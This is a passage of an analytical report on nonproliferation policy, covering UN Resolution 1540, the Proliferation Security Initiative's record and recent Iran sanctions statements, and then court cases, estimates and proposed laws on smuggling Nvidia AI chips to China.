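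The answer changes if the ship is properly registered in North Korea and flies its flag, because Resolution 1874 still requires North Korea's consent to an inspection on the high seas. If North Korea refused, it would have to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection, but the resolution does not authorize force if it fails to do so. The So San's crew gave up the protection of a flag, the best legal protection they had, when they painted out the ship's name.

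But if a different country, under no embargo, sent the same missiles to a buyer that was also not under embargo, a navy that found them on the high seas would still have to let them go.

### Resolution 1540

The PSI covers goods already in transit, while Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, covers the workshops, brokers and banks that make, trade and finance them. The resolution is binding, unlike the Paris principles, because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace.

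Bush had asked for such a resolution in September 2003, before anyone outside a few governments knew about the Libyan order. Khan's confession the following February gave him a much better argument. A week later, Bush described the network in a speech in Washington and called on the Council to act quickly. He also proposed extending the PSI beyond shipments to "shutting down facilities, seizing materials, and freezing assets".

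The resolution imposes three main duties on every state. States must give no support to non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or finance such weapons. They must also control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing their borders, and regulating exports, transshipment and brokering.

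The third duty covers much the same activities that the law in Malaysia and Dubai had let the network carry out. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, later tightened its rules with an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia did the same with its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The resolution was not the only pressure on them, and Malaysia took six years to act, but it gave both countries an obligation they could no longer dismiss as an American demand.

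The resolution would still have missed some of what Khan's network did. Its definition of "related materials" covers goods that appear in international arrangements or on national control lists, so it includes finished centrifuge parts but not the unlisted aluminium that the Malaysian factory bought. Its definition of a non-state actor is more awkward, because it covers only people who are not acting under a state's lawful authority. If Khan's later claim that he had followed his government's orders were true, the duty to outlaw private trade would not have applied to him, and Pakistan would have broken other rules instead.

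The resolution also gives no one new powers at sea. An early American draft called on states to interdict suspect shipments if necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, China objected, and the final text asks states only to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Other scholars say Russia also opposed the draft wording. The United States thus failed to get the Council to endorse interdiction, the PSI's central activity, less than a year after Krakow.

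### Who checks, and what they find

The Council set up a committee of its own members, originally for two years, to follow what states were doing. It has renewed the committee's mandate several times, most recently in 2022, and the current mandate runs until November 2032. Governments send the committee reports on their laws. A small group of experts enters the information in a standard table for each country, which shows which laws are missing, and the committee tries to match states that need help with others willing to provide it.

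By the committee's 2022 review, about 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report. That is a high figure given that the committee cannot punish states that ignore it, but a government may report an export control law and have no officers who can recognise a centrifuge part. The committee also does not investigate individual smuggling cases, so its tables contain much more information about laws than about whether governments enforce them.

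### Whether the Council may legislate for the world

India and Pakistan led the objections to Resolution 1540 in 2004. States normally accept new legal duties by signing treaties, and the Security Council usually responds to a particular threat, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The resolution instead set general rules with no end date for all 191 countries then in the UN, most of which had no vote on it. The five permanent members, all of which had nuclear weapons, could veto any change. The critics feared that the fifteen-member Council would get used to making law by resolution. It had already made law this way once, on terrorist financing, after the attacks of September 2001.

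The sponsors replied that every UN member had agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council had also declared in January 1992 that the spread of these weapons threatened international peace. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states and barely covered a private dealer in Dubai. A new treaty would have taken years, and the governments with the weakest controls could have stayed out of it. The resolution's supporters could add that it left each country to write its own laws.

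The SUA protocol has since strengthened the argument about delay. It went through the usual negotiation, signature and ratification, and more than twenty years later it binds fewer than a third of the world's states. Resolution 1540 bound all of them at once, including Pakistan, which was then on the Security Council and voted for the resolution despite its objections.

The critics had a stronger case about consent. The Council had not negotiated the rules with most of the countries that had to apply them, so it depended on their goodwill to carry out general duties by setting up working licensing offices. The rules passed in April 2004 partly because they left terms like "appropriate" and "effective" undefined, and governments that did not want strict controls have been able to interpret those terms loosely ever since.

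## The PSI's record from 2003 to 2026

Endorsing the PSI's principles does not bind anyone, so supporters defended the initiative by pointing to the shipments it had stopped. Their favourite example, the BBC China, was a doubtful one.

### Who deserves credit for the BBC China

On 31 December 2003, the day American officials confirmed the seizure, a State Department spokesman said it showed the PSI was "robust, producing results". Boese collected several later versions of the claim. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment, and Bolton said much the same that year. On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, called the seizure a very important success of the PSI and wrongly said the cargo had come from North Korea.

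Two days before Rice's remark, John Wolf, who had been assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation during the operation, told Boese that it was "separate" from the PSI. He said it came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said that the governments had acted in the spirit of the PSI, but that "it was not a PSI operation". Wolf still called the PSI a "very important initiative if made to work".

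The administration then retreated. On 31 May Rice described the PSI only as the "framework for action" for the seizure, and the department's spokesman explained that other efforts had helped to find and stop the ship. But for the PSI's fifth anniversary in 2008, its architect Robert Joseph and a former White House colleague wrote a newspaper article that again implied the seizure was a PSI triumph, according to Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*.

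Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary for arms control, told Boese in June 2005 that nobody could say whether an interdiction by several PSI countries was a "PSI interdiction", and that he was "mystified by this bizarre measure of success". He cared instead that interdictions were happening and that traffickers' lives had become more complicated.

Rademaker was right that the PSI has no ships or officers of its own, so no operation can belong to it alone. But he said he would count any successful operation by participating countries as a success for the PSI. That definition credits the PSI with every seizure its members make, whatever prompted it, and counts no missed shipment against it. Wolf is more convincing on the facts. The CIA had been working on the Khan network for years, and the PSI's founders had agreed on their principles only about a month before the ship reached Taranto.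 The PSI may have made Germany and Italy quicker to help, as Tobey concluded from his interviews, but the operation did not depend on it.

### Eleven, thirty, dozens

On 31 May 2005, the PSI's second anniversary, Rice said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts "in the last nine months alone". Some of them involved shipments to Iran. Three days later, Rademaker objected to such counts. The Congressional Research Service lists the figures that Joseph gave in 2006. He first cited roughly two dozen occasions between April 2005 and April 2006, then said in July that the PSI had helped to stop more than 30 shipments. By May 2008 he was writing of "dozens of interdictions".

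These figures are compatible. Eleven and two dozen make about 35, minus a small overlap in the spring of 2005. But they may not measure the same thing. Rice counted "efforts", while Joseph counted "occasions" and later "shipments", and one effort could involve several shipments or none.

*The Proliferation Security Initiative: A Glass Half-Full*, a critique published by the Arms Control Association in 2007, suggests that 30 in three years is a rather poor result compared with the average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year recorded in a Stanford University database. The comparison is weak because the PSI also covers missile parts and chemical and biological weapons, so the two counts overlap only in part.

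The critique is stronger on the lack of a comparable figure from before 2003. Germany and other countries had already been stopping such shipments in transit, but no official gave a number for those years to compare with Joseph's. Even a proven increase would be hard to interpret because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it could come from an upsurge in smuggling or from better intelligence. Denmark's ambassador to Washington said in 2005 that missile shipments had fallen significantly since the PSI began. If so, a successful PSI might eventually have fewer interdictions to report.

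Secrecy makes all this worse. Governments say that publishing the details would expose their informants and methods, which is a fair concern after what happened to the Tinners. But American officials admitted in June 2008 that they did not know of every PSI operation, because participants keep some secret from one another, so a complete count may not exist.

### The five cases Washington described

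At a conference in Washington in May 2008, the American government gave foreign officials short accounts of five interdictions. Boese later obtained the briefing paper, which did not name the countries that had acted.

| Date | Cargo and customer | What the governments did | Legal ground mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers suitable for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence | National export controls |
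| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped them and returned them to the supplier's country | Resolution 1696 |
| February 2007 | American-made test equipment for Syria | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States | None |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate, used in rocket propellant, for Iran | An Asian port received the diverted cargo and sent it back | Resolution 1737 |
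| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a Syrian flight to North Korea and back | A country refused the plane permission to fly over | Resolution 1718 |

None of these cases involved boarding a ship on the high seas, and in two of them the goods never left the supplier's territory. Boese concludes that in four of the five it is impossible to know whether the governments would have acted without the PSI, because the transactions already broke national or international law. That conclusion is reasonable for the group as a whole, but the PSI is more likely to have made a difference in some cases than in others.

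The coolers were an ordinary export control matter. The United States told a European government that a company there was preparing the shipment, and the government investigated and refused the licence. Washington had been sending such warnings since the 1970s, often without result, so the PSI may at most have made the European government more willing to listen. Joseph was probably referring to this case when he claimed in July 2006 that PSI cooperation had stopped heavy-water equipment from reaching Iran. The case falls within the nine months that Rice described, so one of the 11 efforts may have been a refused licence.

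Of the five cases, the seizure of equipment bound for Syria is the one in which the PSI is most likely to have played a part. A foreign firm had acted as intermediary for a Syrian purchase of eight vibration test systems and eight humidity chambers, which can be used to test missile components. Someone alerted the authorities at a port on the route, who inspected and seized the shipment. The Paris principles call for such action at ports where smugglers transship goods, and this is the only case for which the briefing paper cited no law or resolution. The port state presumably had some legal power to hold the goods but no evident UN duty to do so, and the PSI could have given it a political reason to act.

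### North Korean shipments

North Korea was the PSI's original concern, but the public record on it is thinner than the record on Iran. According to the 2007 critique, two of Rice's 11 efforts prevented deliveries to North Korea, though she did not describe them.

In October 2006, Security Council Resolution 1718 banned North Korean missile exports, which gave governments firmer legal grounds for stopping them. China and Russia had insisted that the draft drop the authority to use force and a requirement to inspect all North Korean cargo. China voted for the resolution but immediately ruled out stopping any ship or aircraft on or over the high seas. By early 2007, several governments had inspected North Korean ships in their ports, but nobody had reported an interdiction at sea. The port inspectors acted under the resolution and would have had the same authority without the PSI.

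In the Syrian case of June 2007, the United States told another country that it suspected the plane would be collecting missile-related cargo in North Korea. The country refused to let the plane cross its airspace, and the flight never took place. Both Resolution 1718 and the PSI supported this refusal, since the resolution obliged states to cooperate against such transfers and the PSI's Paris principles specifically mention refusing overflight. Refusing overflight has an advantage over seizure because nobody has to search the aircraft. Even a government plane needs permission to enter another country's airspace, so PSI participants could have used the same method against the Pakistani military flight of 2002 if its route crossed their territory.

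Refusing the overflight proved nothing about the cargo, because nobody inspected the plane. Syria could also send another plane by a different route or use a ship. American officials still counted the refusal as a success under their broad definition, which one of them described as when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination".

In 2018, after two more Security Council resolutions had tightened the sanctions, PSI partners issued a joint statement supporting their enforcement. North Korea's centrifuge plants have grown considerably since then. Interdiction may have made them harder to build, but it has not stopped North Korea from building them.

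### What the auditors asked for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried for years to get a better measure than the number of seizures. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) describes a classified 2006 report in which the agency asked for clear policies and performance indicators. Congress endorsed the request in a 2007 law.

GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012) found that the agencies had written the policies but still had no indicators. American officials had led or joined 22 PSI meetings, exercises and similar activities in three years, and GAO could not tell what these had achieved. It suggested linking activities to results. For example, an agency could record how many foreign officials it had trained, then check whether their countries had changed their laws to allow more seizures.

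The State Department rejected this recommendation, although it said it supported such analysis. State and Pentagon officials argued that it was hard to quantify how much an exercise had improved a country's abilities. That is true, but it is hard to reconcile with Rademaker's complaint about counting seizures. If the PSI's real achievement is better-prepared governments, the department needed some way to show the improvement. Malaysia would have made a good test. It sent observers to a PSI exercise in October 2007, passed a strategic trade law in 2010 and later appeared on the list of endorsing states, though it was also under pressure from Resolution 1540.

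*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a monograph by former American officials who helped create the PSI, draws on their experience and on interviews with colleagues in several governments. Such officials know about operations that the public does not, but they were also assessing their own work.

The PSI at least costs little. In the agencies' 2011 report to Congress, the Defense Department put its PSI spending at about $519,000 and expected to spend roughly $1 million a year from 2012 to 2014. These sums cover expenses such as travel, hosting and training, but not ordinary naval operations. No other agency had reported its full costs. If the total is close to these figures, the PSI would be worth the money even if it made a difference to only a handful of shipments.

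### Who joined

The PSI had 11 founding states in 2003, about 60 endorsing states by mid-2005 and more than 90 by 2008. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) lists 116 states, and the total was unchanged in December 2025.

A comparison with the Congressional Research Service's 2018 list shows that twelve states joined over the next six years, nine of them African and the other three small Pacific islands. American officials had worked for this expansion. At the PSI's twentieth anniversary meeting in South Korea in 2023, the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins called Africa "underrepresented" and promised more outreach there (Davenport 2023, *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*).

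One name disappeared. Russia had joined in May 2004 and belonged to the Operational Experts Group, but it is missing from the 2024 list.

Most of the countries through which the Khan network supplied Libya have now endorsed the PSI's principles, including Malaysia, Turkey, Spain, Italy and the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan and South Africa have not. Endorsement commits a government to little. The State Department's suggested steps for participants were full of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "be willing to consider". According to the 2007 critique, it was doubtful that many of the supporters at that time would have stopped a ship merely because Washington asked.

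### Why China, India and Indonesia stayed out

In 2007 the critique listed six important Asian governments outside the PSI: China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Korea. Malaysia and South Korea have since joined, and South Korea hosted the anniversary meeting.

China has questioned the legality and usefulness of interdictions, arguing that dialogue prevents proliferation better than force. It also has a grievance from 1993, when the United States had the Chinese ship Yinhe detained on mistaken intelligence that it was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran.

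India has raised legal doubts too, according to Boese, but it has kept closer to the PSI than China has. It has observed exercises, and both countries sent officials to the 2008 conference. A 2011 Times of India headline, cited by the Congressional Research Service, summed up India's policy as "War Games Fine but No More". India's objection to the SUA protocol suggests that it is also wary of rules about who may trade in nuclear goods, because it built its bomb outside the NPT.

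The 2007 critique does not explain Indonesia's position separately, but it describes the concerns of sceptical governments in general. Some feared that the United States wanted to weaken freedom of navigation and the right of innocent passage. Others disliked the vagueness of "proliferation concern" and "good cause", or did not want voters to see them as Washington's "handmaiden". The concern about navigation is especially relevant to Indonesia because so much foreign shipping passes between its islands.

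The legal objection is strongest on the high seas. Supporters cite Resolutions 1540 and 1718, the SUA protocol, the boarding agreements and the right of self-defence, but none of these gives navies a general right to seize cargo from a foreign ship without consent. Bolton's argument that pre-emptive self-defence could justify an interdiction alarmed some governments. Donald Rumsfeld conceded in 2006 that the PSI "has holes in it".

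PSI participants reply that they act only within existing law. The five disclosed cases support this claim, since officials used export licences, ports and airspace, where a state's authority is clear. The cases do not prove it, because governments would naturally choose their least controversial ones for a public briefing. But the critics cite no unlawful PSI boarding, and after more than twenty years their fear about the high seas looks exaggerated.

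The charge of double standards is harder to answer. Washington made clear that it was aiming the PSI at Iran, North Korea and Syria, not at friendly countries such as India and Pakistan, which had built secret purchasing networks of their own. American officials replied that "the end user is paramount". That is a fair point about dual-use goods, but it does not explain why Pakistan, the source of Khan's exports, should be exempt.

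The complaint about American control is partly about intelligence. A country asked to stop a ship usually has to trust what Washington tells it, and the Yinhe case shows the risk. The 2007 critique proposed bringing the PSI into the UN system, with a budget and a neutral body to assess the intelligence and decide which shipments to stop. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, instead praised the PSI's "flexible consensus of like-minded countries", which did not need "formal permission that often never comes". They had the better argument about speed, and a neutral body would have needed agreement between the United States, China and Russia, which currently cannot agree even on which UN sanctions are in force.

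### Tokyo and the Iran statement

Iran has been the main subject of the PSI's recent public statements. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired on 18 October 2023 under Resolution 2231, which had put the 2015 nuclear agreement into effect. A group of PSI states said they would keep countering Iran's missile and drone activities under their national laws and the PSI principles. For the next two years they tried to enforce the restrictions voluntarily, since the Security Council no longer required them.

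In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the "snapback" procedure, which restores the older UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted. The Council did not vote to do so, and six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force that September (Daily Baltic, *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

Japan hosted the next major exercise, Pacific Shield 25, in Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. Experts from 26 countries attended, according to the PSI's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). They worked through a scenario on paper, while forces from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States practised off the Boso Peninsula. Japan's coast guard, customs and police held a separate port exercise in Tokyo Bay. If the five disclosed cases are typical, the port exercise was more realistic than the one at sea.

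The participants committed to carrying out the resolutions on North Korea and the restored ones on Iran. They also discussed cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers", which include sending designs or know-how electronically. Intercepting cargo does not stop electronic transfers, so preventing them falls to export licensing, policing and intelligence.

On 2 October 2026, PSI participants issued a joint statement to mark a year since the sanctions returned. They promised to prevent the supply of goods for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, including indirect transfers through their territory, and to share information about such trade quickly. They also agreed to review their national laws where necessary and to support interdictions. The pledges also cover drones and conventional arms, as the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported in *56 دولة تتعهد بحرمان إيران من امتلاك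 مواد لبرنامجيها النووي والصاروخي* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran* adds that the signatories expressed support for Operation Economic Outcast, an American sanctions campaign.

Fifty-six states signed the joint statement, slightly fewer than half the number that endorse the PSI. The United States and Lithuania signed, as did Greece and Cyprus (Garantzioti, 2026, *Κύπρος και Ελλάδα συμμετέχουν σε κοινή δήλωση 56 χωρών για επαναφορά περιορισμών*). Cyprus's signature has some practical value because the country has a large shipping registry and a boarding agreement with Washington. The signatures of the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Turkey would matter more, because the Khan network made or shipped its goods there, but neither Veto nor The Jerusalem Post lists the signatories.

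The United States was already at war with Iran by then, and its navy had been conducting blockade operations around the Strait of Hormuz since at least April, so it had little need of the PSI to stop ships in the Gulf. The statement matters more for ports, airspace and licensing offices far from the fighting, where other governments decide what may pass.

Many of those governments will look to the Security Council, whose permanent members disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. At a meeting recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*, China called on the Council to carry out the termination of the measures under Resolution 2231, while Britain defended the snapback as lawful and rejected Russia and China's arguments. The dispute affects operations like those American officials described in 2008, when they cited Resolutions 1696 and 1737 as grounds for stopping the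 steel plates and the sodium perchlorate. Both resolutions are among the six that the snapback restored. A port authority whose government shares China's view would now need another reason to send such a cargo back.

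## AI chip smuggling: a present-day supply network

UN resolutions covered the steel plates and rocket propellant that governments turned back on their way to Iran in 2006 and 2007, but no such resolution covers AI chips. Most of the restrictions on the chips are American, and the United States also applies them to chips that have already left the country. Other countries along the route may have no law of their own against re-exporting them. Singapore, for example, arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million and charged them with fraud, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

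### The chips and who may buy them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first developed for computer graphics. They do many simple calculations at once, and training or running a large AI model consists largely of such calculations. The American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after GPUs. Manufacturers mount up to eight of them on a circuit board called a baseboard and build the boards into servers. Leading AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips to train their models.

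The United States introduced wide-ranging controls on AI chips in 2022 and requires a licence to send advanced ones to China or Hong Kong. The official reason is that the controlled goods could add significantly to another country's military potential, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Chinese developers have good reason to want the advanced chips, since CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

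The export rules change often. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, which the government had previously forbidden. The more powerful Blackwell generation stayed under export controls.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips for data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies had been training their models in data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). They did not need to smuggle the chips, because the chips never entered China. The rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026) and requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

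Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, on conditions that could favour American cloud companies over their competitors in Thailand (The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026)). CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The exemption may allow such deals if its conditions cover only where a company is headquartered and not who owns it.

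### Operation Gatekeeper

On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, prosecutors in Houston revealed that they had broken up a ring that smuggled H100s and H200s. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his shell company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

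The Wire China reconstructed the scheme from the court papers. Hsu first bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that an American customer would use them, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part. Lenovo said that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork in an otherwise standard domestic sale.

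The next order was much larger, at 300 baseboards that held 2,400 chips and cost $55.6 million. In January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on the boards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. In February he tried to send the first boards out through Atlanta, but agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, detained the shipment.

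Hsu then turned to a group of Chinese-run warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, whose company serviced computers for internet cafes and karaoke businesses, directed the work there through a group chat of 20 to 30 people. Workers covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The goods were shipped to Canada with paperwork describing them as adapters, and probably went on to China. Investigators found five such shipments.

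The scheme collapsed in May 2025, after someone told investigators about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent within two days and soon removed the chips without announcing it. The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the goods first.

Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, allegedly organised the inspection. His team opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes while investigators watched on surveillance cameras, and an associate then wired the ransom to a government-controlled account. The smugglers arrived with three lorries the next day, and the agents detained the goods. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

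The U.S. Department of Justice values the seized chips at more than $50 million. Prosecutors also estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, and that Hsu paid $53 million of the roughly $160 million he agreed to spend, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. These figures cannot all describe Hsu's purchases. Agents probably also seized other suppliers' goods, since a vendor in Massachusetts had sent two of the loads meant for the New Jersey warehouse. At Hsu's prices, $50 million would have bought about 2,200 chips.

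Investigators knew in February that Hao Global was trying to export controlled chips, but the detention in Atlanta apparently did not lead them to the warehouses where the trade had moved. They found those through a tip three months later.

### Dummy servers for the inspectors

The second case is far bigger and involves insiders at the manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

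According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and signed documents saying it would use them itself. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025, and servers worth at least $510 million went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

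Super Micro's own compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas in the buyer's warehouses, prosecutors say. The team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, cameras recorded Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

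Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is still at large. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, who they say financed purchases for a Singapore company called Megaspeed and its customers. The US attorney said that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

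Other cases involve similar methods. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer on paper was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid because chips for those countries did not then need a licence. The November rule removes that advantage. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chips, and allege that 74 of the servers entered China. One of the accused is a senior manager at Nvidia, the first of its employees known to face such charges, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

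### How many chips get through

CNAS estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Its model simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and forward some of the chips.

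Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much each one orders. The model therefore gives each unknown a range of plausible values, based where possible on reported cases. It picks a value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median of the simulated totals is 140,000. Their spread reflects the researchers' uncertainty about the inputs, so more runs would not narrow it. The ranges could be too high if journalists happened to report the largest cases, or too low if the best smugglers escaped notice.

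Two rougher figures are of the same order of magnitude, but neither is strong support. The researchers found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, however, or advertise the same chips twice. In 2024, a Chinese start-up founder guessed that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

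The New York case is a better check on the low end of the range. One smuggler in CNAS's sources sold servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip, while Hsu paid Lenovo about $23,000 a chip for bare baseboards. At those prices, the $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 would have held between 10,000 and 22,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one network moved as many chips in a few weeks as the low estimate gives for the whole trade in 2024. The years differ, but a 2024 total of only 10,000 chips is hard to believe.

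The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. The CNAS researchers expected the share to grow after Washington restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025. The later decision to allow H200 sales may have reduced it.

### What the chip makers say

Nvidia disputes how much smuggling matters, though it does not deny that it happens. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", since Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. The company also says that China makes more than enough chips for its armed forces and would not want to depend on American ones.

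The point about repairs is reasonable for the largest data centres. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, agrees that schemes like Hsu's could not supply the hundred thousand or more chips that the most advanced models need, but he says a few thousand would still be useful to research institutes or military users who run simulations. The New York case weakens Nvidia's argument because it involved servers worth $510 million, which is much more than a few assorted parts. An American official also told Reuters in early 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which it could not have bought legally in China.

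Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". That describes Hsu's purchases well enough, since Nvidia sold to Lenovo, which sold to Hao Global. The excuse is weaker when the chipmaker or server builder could see the final buyer. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts more of the responsibility on the server builders and asks whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully.

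### Inspections and informers

An end-use check is a visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. The New York case shows how a determined buyer can defeat one. Inspectors can't rule out a replica just by counting boxes and reading serial numbers, so they also need to see the machines switched on or get some other proof that they work.

Checks also require staff. CNAS calculated that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were probably more than twice the annual enforcement budget of BIS. The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in 2026, up from $191 million, but The Wire China reports that the bureau has steadily lost employees since the start of 2025.

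Paying informants would cost less. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports. A House committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025), and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. That programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has helped to collect at least $7 billion since 2011.

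Rewards for informants should work well against chip smuggling because it involves many people who could report it. A warehouse worker who sticks new labels over Nvidia's name can see that something is wrong, and Gong's group chat alone had at least 20 members. The programme would be less useful against people who work in China, where informants would take a greater risk.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signal

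Another proposal is for the chip itself to show roughly where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler cannot make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can only add delay.

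Real replies take longer than the formula predicts, because light is slower in cables and the cables rarely run straight. An honest owner with a poor connection might fail the test as a result, and the verifier needs servers fairly close to the declared site. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that cannot be copied, so that a smuggler can't leave a dummy server or another machine in Singapore to answer for it.

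Location verification cannot find a chip that never replies. The authorities would learn only that the chip is missing and who bought it, so CNAS suggests making regular proof of location a condition of the export licence. The method also does not show who is using a chip remotely, so it would not flag the Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. *Chip Security Act* (wtfvote.us, 2025) records the vote as 42 to 0, but *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a voice vote.

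The bill would require some way of tracking the location of advanced chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, statements by the company, or location signals from the chips. Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer supplied statements and passed an inspection, so an exporter allowed to rely on inspections or statements might satisfy the law while the servers were in China.

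The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but he took part in the technical discussions he described. Both statements could be true, because the association called the requirements only "potentially" infeasible.

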